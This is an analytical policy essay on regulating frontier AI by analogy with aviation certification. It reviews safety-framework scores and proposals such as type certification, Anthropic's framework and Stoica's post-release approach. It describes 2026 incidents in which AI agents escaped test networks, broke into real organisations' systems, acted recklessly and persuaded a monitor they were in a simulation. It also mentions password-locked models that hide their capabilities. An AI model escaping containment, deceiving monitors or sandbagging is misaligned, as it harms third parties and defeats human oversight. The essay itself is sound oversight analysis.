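With m at one in a billion, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs, which would take about 73,000 years to test at a million inputs per second. Pass-or-fail testing would need only about 4.6 billion trials for the same confidence, provided none failed. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative, but they don't report a sample size or any measured results for the braking system.

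Assuming a normal distribution doesn't make the estimate reliable either, because a one in a billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average, and a sample of 1,000 rarely contains anything beyond four. A test of the curve's shape therefore can't check the tail where such events lie, and the estimate depends on extrapolating beyond the data, much as in Butler and Finelli's example of the 23 bugs. Levy and Perl report that RoMA came within 1% of exact calculations on small collision avoidance networks. If this means one percentage point, that margin is ten million times the one in a billion target.

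When researchers altered single characters in sentences given to language models, the scores often failed the test for a normal distribution even after the transformation. The estimates still differed from the exact values by less than 0.2 percentage points in the cases they could check, but the formal guarantee no longer held. Levy and Perl suggest certifying only changes for which the assumption of normality holds, such as replacing words with others of similar meaning. The certificate would then be valid but cover fewer conditions, and users would have to know its limits.

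The method also excludes deliberate attacks and inputs outside the agreed range, and it can miss a small region of inputs where the network fails badly. Levy and Perl list the governance of general-purpose models among the open problems. Their proposal is therefore most useful for systems with a defined task and less strict limits on failure rates. A developer could easily run the roughly 23,000 samples that Hoeffding's inequality requires to estimate a rate to within one percentage point with 99% confidence.

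### Standards that are feasible now

Security is the most promising area for detailed rules, because engineers know how to encrypt files, limit access and keep records of who used a system. The European Code of Practice already specifies much of this. It describes the attackers that a developer must withstand and doesn't require a probability of failure, so it avoids the problem of random samples. A regulator could write a similar rule for misuse, such as requiring that a specified outside team fail to get past a model's safeguards in 1,000 hours of work. Passing would be weaker evidence than a type certificate, because another team might find a new technique the next day, but companies would at least face the same test.

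A government could also standardise how developers conduct and report tests, even before anyone agrees on a passing score. Developers would have to report the exact version of the model, the tools connected to it, the source of the test inputs, the number of attempts and failures, and how the answers were judged. An auditor could then see that 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, but not below 0.1%, and only for similar inputs. The standard could require new tests after specified changes, as the FAA does for each version of a network. It could also require developers to isolate dangerous tests from the internet, and an inspector can check that isolation directly.

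Where a model controls equipment, regulators can limit how much anyone depends on it. Littlewood and Strigini describe guidelines for British nuclear plants under which designers could never assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that had to be safer than that needed a separate safeguard. The same rule would suit a water company that uses a frontier model to control its pumps, since an independent valve could shut off the supply if chemical levels became dangerous. The rule would help much less against a criminal who used the model to attack the water company, because the model's developer has no control over whether the company installs such a valve.

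## How frontier AI developers' safety frameworks have performed

Frontier AI developers have written and applied their own safety frameworks since 2023, with few outside technical standards to meet. There is now some evidence of how risk management works under these conditions, from outside assessments of the frameworks and, since July 2026, from Anthropic's and OpenAI's detailed accounts of several serious incidents.

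### What the frameworks leave undecided

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They based 65 weighted criteria on risk management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, then checked each framework for commitments that met them. They published all 780 scores, one per company for each criterion, with the passages and reasoning behind each, so readers can dispute any of them.

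The scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best commitment among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score if a company copied the best of its peers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

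Even the imaginary company does badly on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes acceptance criteria. Every real company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Companies often promised to avoid "severe" harm or keep risk "acceptable" without setting conditions an outsider could check. Several compared a model's risk with that of models competitors had already released. This could lower standards across the industry, because one careless release would make the next seem harmless by comparison.

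Stelling and colleagues' percentages reflect whether a commitment exists in writing, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. They used a demanding benchmark that three of them had helped to write. A company may also do careful work that it doesn't publish, so its score can understate its safety. A score can also overstate safety if a company's system is better on paper than in practice, as Boeing's SMS was.

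The finding on acceptance criteria is more reliable than the total scores because reviewers using other methods reached it too. Ziosi and colleagues, who compared five frameworks, also found capability thresholds without a stated rationale. Anthropic explained more than most, saying it had loosely modelled its levels on American rules for handling dangerous biological materials. But this doesn't explain why a particular capability belongs at a particular level. Because the thresholds generally aren't tied to severity or likelihood, an outsider can't tell whether a company's top level for cyberattacks represents as much risk as its top level for biological weapons, or whether two companies' levels match.

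Siméon Campos of SaferAI co-wrote both studies, so they aren't fully independent. Collman, Rogero and Brewer start from a different position in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They think anyone who built superintelligence with today's understanding would most likely cause a disaster, and they suspect companies avoid numbers because honest ones would look unacceptable. Readers who reject that suspicion can still check the observation behind it, which is that none of the five frameworks they reviewed stated an acceptable level of remaining risk or described a process for estimating probabilities. They also noticed that Anthropic had removed a promise to plan its finances for a pause in training. Stelling and colleagues likewise found commitments that had weakened between versions without a clear explanation.

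It may be unfair to blame companies for all of this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) distinguishes three kinds of problems: those that persist because scientists disagree, those that arise because AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but haven't done it. A company without a senior executive responsible for risk can appoint one quickly, but no company can decide by itself how to turn a score on a biology test into a probability of catastrophe. This may explain why the best commitments on governance are much stronger than those on risk analysis, where developers have fewer methods to borrow.

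### Estimating the risk from outside

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) tried three hazard analysis methods from systems safety on a typical frontier developer that uses AI agents to write its own code. They based their description of this developer on published frameworks, company reports and laws. They concluded that a definitive risk assessment would need operational data that companies don't publish, so they used each method to find where the public information ran out.

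Analysts usually estimate the probability of an accident by breaking it into steps, assigning a probability to each and combining them. Carlucci and colleagues explain that this fails for loss of control over a model because nobody has an accepted list of the steps, no catastrophe has occurred from which to calculate a rate, and tests of how inclined a model is to misbehave are still immature. The risk of criminals using AI for cyberattacks is easier to estimate, because analysts have a standard breakdown of attacks and decades of data on them. Developers therefore have a better excuse for giving no numbers on loss of control than on cyberattacks.

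The public documents were also vague about responsibilities. They described monitoring and access controls in some detail, but did not identify who assesses catastrophic risk, who reports incidents or who can pause a model. They identified someone who can expand a model's use, but nobody who can restrict it. Carlucci and colleagues claim only that outsiders can't check whether these jobs are filled.

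Developers have much more data than outsiders, yet their published estimates are mostly verbal too. In 2025 Anthropic put the risk of sabotage by two of its models at "very low but not negligible", according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Aviation regulations also use words such as "extremely improbable", but the FAA has published a number to go with them. Without a number, a company could also call the risk from its next model "very low", and nobody could tell how much the risk had grown.

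### Safety cases and who accepts them

Several developers now use safety cases or something close to them. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, as Collman and colleagues quote it, allowed general release of a model that had reached one of the framework's thresholds only after a company body had found the safety case adequate. Anthropic makes a similar kind of argument in its sabotage reports and has had outsiders examine it. The company gave METR (2026) the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's published review covered both the argument and what Anthropic had removed from the public version.

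The usual definition of a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* follows, covers only deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, extends the idea to training. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has dealt with before.

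A British oil company can't operate a platform until the regulator accepts its safety case. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, senior management can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. If safety cases follow the same process, OpenAI will both write and accept them. Other developers document even fewer internal checks. Seven of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on involving internal auditors, and most scored zero on having a dedicated risk executive. Companies do consult outside experts, but Ziosi and colleagues found that they differ in when they consult them and how much they involve them.

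### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

To test whether a model can break into computers, developers give it a practice target on an isolated network. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from such a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search began on July 23, and the company stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. It began notifying the organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two organisations it had managed to reach by then hadn't noticed the intrusions.

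The tests had run on networks built by an outside partner, Irregular. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, and neither had checked carefully enough to notice.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats this as a failure of management as well as of equipment. Anthropic had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test network. It had done other safety work that spring, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and freezing changes to its training environments for about a month, during which it found problems in more than 10% of them. But this work had overlooked tests, especially those on other companies' networks, and staff generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.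 The Air Midwest crash similarly originated in work that an airline had outsourced without enough supervision. An SMS is supposed to draw managers' attention to such hazards.

Anthropic quickly paused tests until it had built a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to leave the test environment, and it suspended riskier training environments for several weeks. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to using a network with no internet access by default, verifying this before every evaluation, telling the model what is out of bounds, and monitoring it in real time. These practices are close to prescriptive rules, and Anthropic wrote them within about a month of the first disclosure. This gives some support to the view that companies working under an SMS can produce the material for a baseline layer.

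In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. On September 9 it revised this view, concluding that the models had also discounted evidence that their targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Its audits before release had found no sign of misbehaviour this serious. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

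The September report also added a fourth incident, from January. The original search, which covered 141,006 test runs and relied on an AI agent, had missed a set of records. Anthropic found them only while collecting material for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident of similar severity.

### OpenAI's missed warning and its pauses

OpenAI had a chance to prevent its incident. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an unauthorised message board and that agents had reached the internet without permission. This activity caused an outage in early July, but the leaders who dealt with the outage did not understand the activity's significance. They had the affected service repaired and allowed testing to resume. By July 8 agents were online again, and over the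 following days they broke into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and OpenAI connected the two events the next day. People had seen the problem, but the information hadn't reached those who needed it, as with the flight before the Lion Air crash. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how this happened.

The main model involved was an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its systemic risk processes to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases. A framework designed mainly around release may not adequately address the period when a model has the fewest safeguards.

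After the incident, OpenAI isolated the prototype, delayed frontier training runs and tightened its controls. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the incident and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in the company's framework, which calls for safeguards during development as well as before release. This is the best evidence in the record that a threshold written in advance can influence an expensive decision. It isn't conclusive, because the company had just suffered a very public failure and might have slowed down anyway.

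The corrections didn't fully work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that a research model gained limited internet access in September, and that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. It can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, a limit that is unusually easy to verify because an inspector could give the order and time the response. Safety assurance is meant to find weaknesses through deliberate exercises like the one described in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, in which the company had its strongest models attack the new barriers and they found previously unknown routes to the internet.

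### What a containment rule might have prevented

Suppose that before 2026 a regulator had barred anyone from testing a model's hacking ability with reduced safeguards until an independent person had confirmed that the test network had no route to the internet. If a model got online anyway, all such tests would have to stop until the developer had found the cause.

Checking the networks for open connections would probably have prevented Anthropic's four incidents. Anthropic believes they wouldn't have occurred on properly isolated networks, and such a check requires no advance in AI science. As with the missing bolts on the Alaska Airlines aircraft, people already knew the correct arrangement, but nobody had checked that it was in place.

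The effect on OpenAI would have depended on the wording. Its test machines weren't supposed to have internet access, but they could reach an internal service that did, and the models used that service to get online. The company might have certified in good faith that the machines were offline. A rule that also prohibited indirect routes would have required a different design, much like the one OpenAI has since adopted. The duty to stop might have mattered more, because it would have applied in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but someone would still have had to report what the internal team had seen.

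Some tests need internet access to be realistic. In another incident, disclosed on August 4, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. A regulator that required containment would have to allow exceptions, probably including some of the most dangerous tests. Containment also would not make a reckless model behave better once customers had connected it to their own systems.

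### Who decided that it was safe to resume

OpenAI resumed testing in July on its own judgement, which proved wrong. It also decided for itself when to end the September pause. Anthropic had restarted tests with outside partners by August 31, when it was still planning an independent review with METR. After the door plug accident, by contrast, Boeing's customers couldn't fly the affected aircraft again until they had done the inspections the FAA required.

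Outside investigators improved what the public knows about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to METR (2026), the visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the investigators back after they raised questions about its data, and eventually gave them a more complete set of transcripts. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that they found roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly. Earlier accounts had suggested one or two.

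METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers only June 26 to July 13 and concentrates on the models, so it doesn't investigate why managers missed the warning in May. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI also hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings and help identify changes to its procedures. None of these outsiders had the power to keep training stopped.

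METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and lets investigators see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees about confidential matters. But the investigators still depend on the company's permission.

### Two readings of the same events

On a favourable reading, these companies did what a good SMS requires. They stopped work, looked for causes, told the people affected, and changed their procedures within weeks, although they had no technical standard to follow. Anthropic disclosed intrusions that the victims hadn't noticed and later published evidence against its first explanation. Aviation has often been slower. Boeing received reports about its part-removal procedure for ten years without fixing it, and the FAA took 25 years to act on a recommendation about jammed controls.

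A less favourable reading is that the companies corrected themselves by standards they had written and could change. Their discoveries also depended partly on luck. One intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months, and Anthropic began its search only because a competitor had disclosed an incident. Once public attention fades, either company could decide that its new precautions are too burdensome and relax them without anyone else's approval.

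The first reading is right about what these companies were able to do, but the second raises the more important question of whether they and their competitors will do it reliably. An SMS without a baseline layer can evidently find and correct serious problems, but in these cases it did so after the models had entered other organisations' systems. An ordinary inspection could have prevented at least some of the harm.

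The number of incidents is also uncertain because it depends on who looks and how well. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. Even a company that is willing to look can miss some incidents. When Anthropic tried new monitors on its old transcripts, one type that reads a model's reasoning failed to flag the Claude Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

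Nobody can yet use incidents to check the scores that reviewers give to safety frameworks, because the number of incidents a company discloses depends partly on whether it looks for them. Anthropic had the highest score of the twelve companies and has since disclosed four intrusions, but a company that never searches its transcripts will have none to disclose.

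## Proposals to build the missing layer or manage without it

In the incidents of 2026, developers decided for themselves when it was safe to run a test or resume training. Several proposals would give such decisions to someone outside the company, while another would rely less on advance approval and more on monitoring models in use. Nobody has tried any of these proposals in full on frontier AI, so their supporters argue mainly by comparison with aircraft, drugs, banks and nuclear plants.

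### Type certification for models

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out an early and detailed plan for certifying frontier models, adapted mostly from FAA type certification. It imagines a Federal AI Administration that would examine any model its developer planned to train with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic calculations). Most smaller models would be exempt, though the agency could include one with an unusual design.

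The developer applies for permission to train a model. In the application, the developer describes the model's design and data, the training schedule, the safety measures and the security of the data centres, and predicts what the model will be able to do at several points during training. A board of agency officials and independent experts checks all this before training starts.

Suppose the developer predicts that its model will solve 40% to 50% of the tasks on a hacking test halfway through training, and the model solves 70%. The developer has to revise its later predictions, and the agency can demand stronger security or pause the run. A developer that guesses too low therefore risks a delay, while one that guesses too high pays for precautions it doesn't need.

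While the model trains, the agency writes a certification basis and the developer plans tests to show that the model meets it. One requirement might cap the rate of harmful answers on a standard bias test. The agency can add special conditions if training reveals something new. For example, a model that learns to use the internet by itself might have to obey robots.txt files, which list the parts of a website that automated visitors should not access. The FAA added 32 special conditions for the Airbus A380.

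After training, the developer runs the tests. The agency has full access to the model, repeats a sample of the tests without announcing which ones, and may add private tests. If the model passes, the agency issues a "model deployment card" that lists the conditions under which the developer may deploy it, and any other deployment is illegal. The developer must then report incidents, tell the agency about changes and repeat capability tests as new tools appear. The agency can inspect the developer and suspend or revoke the certificate.

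Salvador's plan would supply nearly all six functions of aviation's baseline layer. The main gap is licensing, because the agency would certify data centres but not the people who use the model. The plan is stricter than aviation about when approval is needed. A manufacturer can build a prototype before the FAA approves the design, but Salvador wants approval before training because thieves could steal a finished model, or its developer could use it internally, before any release. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports this reasoning. OpenAI never meant to release the main model that carried it out, so an agency that examined only products for sale might not have seen it.

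The plan does not specify what the certification basis would contain. Salvador proposes general rules for writing requirements but no list of them, and expects a sufficient list to be longer than the whole report. The plan therefore copies the procedures of Part 21 and leaves the equivalent of Part 25 for others to write. Salvador suggests that early versions could rely on broad principles while the agency gains experience. This is a reasonable way to start, although the agency, unlike the FAA, would have no established level of safety to compare a novel design with.

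### Why approval may fit AI poorly

Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Carson Ezell examined advance approval in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). *Certified Safe* reports that they think approval works with "large samples and well-defined risks", which frontier AI doesn't have. A drug company can give a medicine to thousands of patients and count how many develop heart problems. An AI developer can run millions of tests, but nobody has a sample of AI catastrophes to estimate how often they happen.

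The best reply is that a regulator may not need a precise estimate. Salvador suggests requiring developers to keep risk below a clearly unacceptable level and to reduce it further as far as is reasonably practicable. Britain's offshore regulator uses a similar test, but an AI regulator would find it harder to apply without the same body of good practice.

Carpenter and Ezell also warn of what they call the Lucretius problem, in which regulators assume that future harms won't be much worse than past ones. The warning seems right, and public consultation and studies of new threats can reduce the danger but not eliminate it. However, a developer's managers can make the same mistake when they list their own hazards, so the problem isn't a reason to prefer an SMS.

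Companies may also cheat. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with software that lowered emissions in laboratory tests but not on the road. Researchers have shown that a developer could do something similar with a "password-locked" model, which acts less capable until somebody enters a password. A company might also win approval for one model and quietly deploy another. Salvador considers this kind of evasion a serious unsolved problem and recommends protecting and rewarding whistleblowers, because an employee told regulators about Volkswagen's software.

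Carpenter and Ezell add that the number of companies could become too large for an agency to manage. A threshold based on computing power makes this more likely over time. According to estimates that Salvador cites, the computation needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months, and the computation that a dollar buys was doubling about every two years. Adding the two rates gives the number of times the cost halves each month:

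1/8 + 1/24 = 1/6

The cost therefore halves about every six months. A model that cost $150 million to train in 2024 would cost about $1 million by early 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. The agency would miss dangerous models that needed less computation unless it lowered its threshold, and then it would have to examine many more companies.

Carpenter and Ezell still see value in approval. They point out that a company that must satisfy a regulator will test its products more than it otherwise would. It also has a strong reason to behave well if its profits depend on getting the next product approved. This incentive should apply to AI developers, perhaps more than to aircraft manufacturers, because AI models quickly go out of date, while an aircraft design can sell for decades.

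### A power to block releases

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation modelled on agencies like the FAA. He had previously favoured laws that only required developers to disclose their safety practices, because nobody knew what form the most important risks would take and binding rules might have missed them. He thinks the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview have since made the form of those risks clear. He now wants qualified outsiders to test frontier models and the government to have the power to block or reverse a release.

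Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed version, its *Advanced AI Framework*, in the same month. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The financial test keeps the number of covered companies low even as training gets cheaper, but it would exempt a small company with a dangerous model. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

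Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that each developer test its models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The developer would publish a report at least every six months on the risk that remains after its safeguards. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report, examine the company's most capable models and publish a review. According to Anthropic's summary of the proposal, California and New York already require published safety frameworks, so the regular risk reports and independent evaluators would go beyond those laws.

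A government agency could then act in four situations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required documents.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines, stop the developer from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

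This is weaker than the comparison with the FAA suggests, because a developer could release its model unless the agency intervened. One of Anthropic's suggested safeguards would also prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk, which the FAA can do. If an evaluator judged a model safe and the agency's scientists disagreed, the model could stay on sale.

Anthropic proposes limiting the agency's power because a government could abuse a broad one, for example by punishing a developer for its politics. That is a serious concern, and the proposal offers several ways to address it, including making the agency go to court. But the limits make the evaluator's judgement very important, and the framework doesn't define how large a "significant" risk is. The framework would provide an independent finding, though not always before release, and a power to correct problems afterwards.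 It names the main hazards but leaves developers and evaluators to set most of the acceptance criterion.

Amodei went further in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government control over the pace of development. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

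Aviation's baseline layer has no such waiting period. The FAA doesn't restrict how soon Airbus can start designing its next aircraft, because an aircraft doesn't help design its successor. For AI, the waiting period would give evaluators time to find problems in one model before it influenced another. A regulator could enforce the waiting period without knowing how to measure catastrophic risk, but would have to define what counts as a much stronger model.

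The writer Zvi Mowshowitz criticises the reasoning behind these proposals in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He thinks Amodei has to assume that good management and moderate caution can make AI safe enough, and he considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a law requiring every company to follow those practices would still allow a disaster. Amodei replies in effect that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. But Anthropic would make that judgment itself, which is the problem a baseline layer should solve.

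Amodei wants a federal law to let states adopt stricter rules in most areas and to keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness, even if they complied with it. Mowshowitz supports both points.

### A common hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American political document from November, begins with the lack of a common measure of danger. Companies now decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection each needs. The document proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies jointly define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. These bodies would have six months to publish the levels, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control.

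This scale is based on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and laboratory biosafety levels. For example, the agencies might decide that any model able to break into well-defended computers without human help belongs at a level that requires isolated test networks and vetted users. Developers with equally capable models would then need the same protection. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as federal examiners do at large banks, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties.

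The scale would codify hazards and controls, and the company would no longer set all of the acceptance criterion itself. The scale wouldn't set a limit on the risk that remains after safeguards, but neither do biosafety levels, and laboratories still find those useful.

Biosafety levels work partly because a laboratory usually knows which organism it has and can look up how dangerous it is. The dangers of a new AI model have to be found by testing, and the tests may miss some. Anthropic loosely based its own safety levels on biosafety levels, but reviewers still found the thresholds poorly explained, and a government committee with a six-month deadline might do no better.

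However, the proposal includes testing the scale against real incidents, and some of those from 2026 are easy cases. A scale that didn't require an isolated network for hacking tests with reduced safeguards would clearly need revision. The agencies could start with such dangers and leave harder ones, such as loss of control, in broader categories. Even an imperfect scale would make it more difficult for a company to move a model to a lower level when the safeguards became expensive.

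### Auditors and their grades

Several of these plans depend on people outside the company, so the quality of auditing is important. Anthropic acknowledges that the supply of independent evaluators is not yet mature. It suggests published standards for evaluators, perhaps a licensing system, and government or pooled funding so that no evaluator depends on one developer for its income.

It also warns of "evaluator shopping", in which a company hires the evaluator that will demand the least. New Zealand's private building certifiers competed for work in a similar way before the leaking houses became a scandal. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators, partly on how rigorously they explain their reasoning, and randomly assign the best ones to developers in high-stakes cases.

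A January 2026 proposal for independent auditing would add graded levels of assurance. One auditor might spend two weeks reading a developer's documents, while another spends six months inside the company, runs its own tests and checks whether staff have withheld anything. Both may report finding no serious problem, but the second report is much stronger evidence. A published grade would let a regulator, insurer or customer see the difference. A government could also require a higher grade for a more dangerous model.

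A grade of this kind reflects how hard the auditor looked, not how safe the model is. Auditing therefore helps with the independent finding but, as under the White House accord, doesn't supply an acceptance criterion. Supporters of auditing can answer that auditors don't have to treat a company's own standard as final. Under Anthropic's proposal, for instance, evaluators say publicly whether they agree with the company's estimate of the risk. If several evaluators kept objecting to the same weak test, developers and regulators would have a good reason to replace it.

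Amodei also mentions a version in which private organisations do much of a regulator's work under government supervision. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call this idea "regulatory markets". Competition is meant to push private regulators to find better methods. Salvador doubts that a few frontier projects a year could support such a market, and expects private regulators not to share what they learn with one another. Developers might also not trust small firms with their most valuable secrets. Pooled funding could keep some evaluators in business, but it would remove some of the competition between them.

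### An SMS in place of advance approval

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of the software company Databricks, thinks most of these plans put the emphasis in the wrong place. His Fortune article *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (Stoica, 2026) proposes an "AI Safety Management System" centred on how models behave after release.

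Because a frontier model has no fixed task, Stoica argues, a regulator certifying one in advance would have to anticipate every harmful request, every tool the model might use and every setting in which it might work. This is impossible, partly because some of the tools don't exist yet. Governments should instead treat AI more as they treat people. Everyone is capable of crime, but the law punishes only those who commit it. Stoica concludes that regulators should keep evaluating models in real use, concentrate on demonstrable harm and protect companies that monitor their models and disclose incidents in good faith.

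The point about open-ended use is sound, but advance approval can still be useful. The FAA approves aircraft without anticipating everything that could happen to them in service, and asks for new evidence when a design changes. An AI regulator could likewise approve a model for a few trusted partners before allowing general access, and repeat its tests as new tools appeared.

The comparison with people is weaker. Governments require pilots and surgeons to qualify before they start work, even though they don't imprison people for being strong enough to commit murder. Stoica mentions such qualifications too. Unlike a person, a model can also act through thousands of copies at once, so waiting for the first crime before intervening may allow thousands.

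Stoica's proposal resembles an aviation SMS less than its name suggests. An airline runs its own SMS, whereas Stoica describes a framework for government policy. The framework concentrates on continuous independent evaluation, which corresponds mostly to safety assurance, and omits safety policy, safety promotion and much of safety risk management. An airline that closely followed the article's example might fly a new aircraft first and study the results afterwards, while the FAA's fictional Flyslow Aviation does its assessment before flying.

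Stoica also says that regulation should only prevent AI from doing or enabling what would be illegal for a human. But an SMS deals largely with hazards that don't involve breaking the law. For example, the pilots who found their landings increasingly difficult had broken no law, but their airline still needed to know about the problem.

Stoica partly concedes the biggest difference from aviation by accepting that advance testing and certification should serve as a "baseline" alongside continuing scrutiny. Aviation combines them in the same way, so Stoica's disagreement with Amodei or Salvador is about how much the baseline should contain. The article doesn't specify who would set the baseline, what standard a model would have to meet or whether anyone could refuse a release, so readers can't tell whether the plan includes a real baseline.

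Evaluation in real use could find problems that no laboratory test reveals, and it would give regulators the records they now lack. But it would have done little about the incidents of 2026, in which models did damage during tests, either before they were released or without ever being released. It is also of limited use against irreversible harms, such as an epidemic started with a model's help.

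Lawsuits can't easily fill this gap either. Salvador notes that victims would have to prove negligence in a field with few accepted standards of care, and that damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything the developer owns. If a disaster that kills thousands would already bankrupt a company, it has no additional financial reason to prevent one that kills millions. Amodei, too, wants liability to work alongside regulation, not replace it.

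### Cost, capture and expertise

Critics of approval have good reason to worry about delay. The FDA's median time to review a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022, which Salvador presents as evidence that agencies get faster with practice. But Salvador also thinks that no lead in frontier AI lasts longer than a year, so even an 11-month review would use up nearly all of a developer's lead. Under the plan, officials and developers save time by agreeing on the tests while the model is still training. Salvador still lists delay among the challenges that need much more work.

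OpenAI's pauses in 2026 suggest that a leading developer can survive a delay of some weeks. But a pause is easier to bear when the company can end it at will, and harder when competitors abroad continue. Approval would be least burdensome if the agency concentrated on the few models with new dangerous abilities and let small updates through quickly. The 737 MAX shows the risk of letting updates through quickly, because Boeing presented that aircraft as an update too.

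Approval may favor large companies over small ones, because large companies can afford more lawyers and testers, and agencies tend to move faster with applicants they already know. Large companies may also influence the agency that regulates them. Company fees supplied slightly more than half of the FDA's $4.6 billion budget for the safety of medical products in 2024, and an AI agency might depend on fees from even fewer companies. Salvador recommends subsidizing new companies and taking care in how the agency uses fees.

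Some of the proposals also come from people and companies that could benefit from them. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and works with evaluators, so a law requiring both would cost it less than it would cost some rivals. Stoica is executive chairman of Arena, which evaluates AI models using its users' judgements, and continuous evaluation in real use would probably increase demand for such services. These interests don't refute the arguments, but they suggest that a government should be wary of letting one company's current practice define the legal minimum.

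The risk of regulatory capture is more a reason to design an agency carefully than a reason to do without one, because a developer that writes its own acceptance criterion already has the power that capturing a regulator would give it.

Expertise may be the hardest of these problems to solve with money. About 9% of Americans with doctorates work in government, but only about 5% of those with doctorates in AI do. The FAA's aircraft certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists, and the FAA still failed to understand MCAS. An AI agency would have fewer products to examine and could borrow experts from universities. Unlike any developer, it could also see every company's test results and build up a private collection of tests. This advantage would take years to develop, so it would help least with the first models the agency examined.

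### Which proposals need standards first

The proposals differ in how much knowledge they require before they can begin. In the table, "technical standards" means requirements for the model or its safeguards, not rules about paperwork or auditors' qualifications.

| Proposal | Baseline functions it would supply | Technical standards needed first | Standards it could generate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model certification in *Certified Safe* | Nearly all, except licensing of users | Many for full certification, though it could start with principles | Special conditions and accepted tests that later become general rules |
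| Anthropic's June framework | Independent finding, correction, a list of main hazards | Few, but evaluators need a shared idea of "significant" risk | Common test methods, drawn from published reviews |
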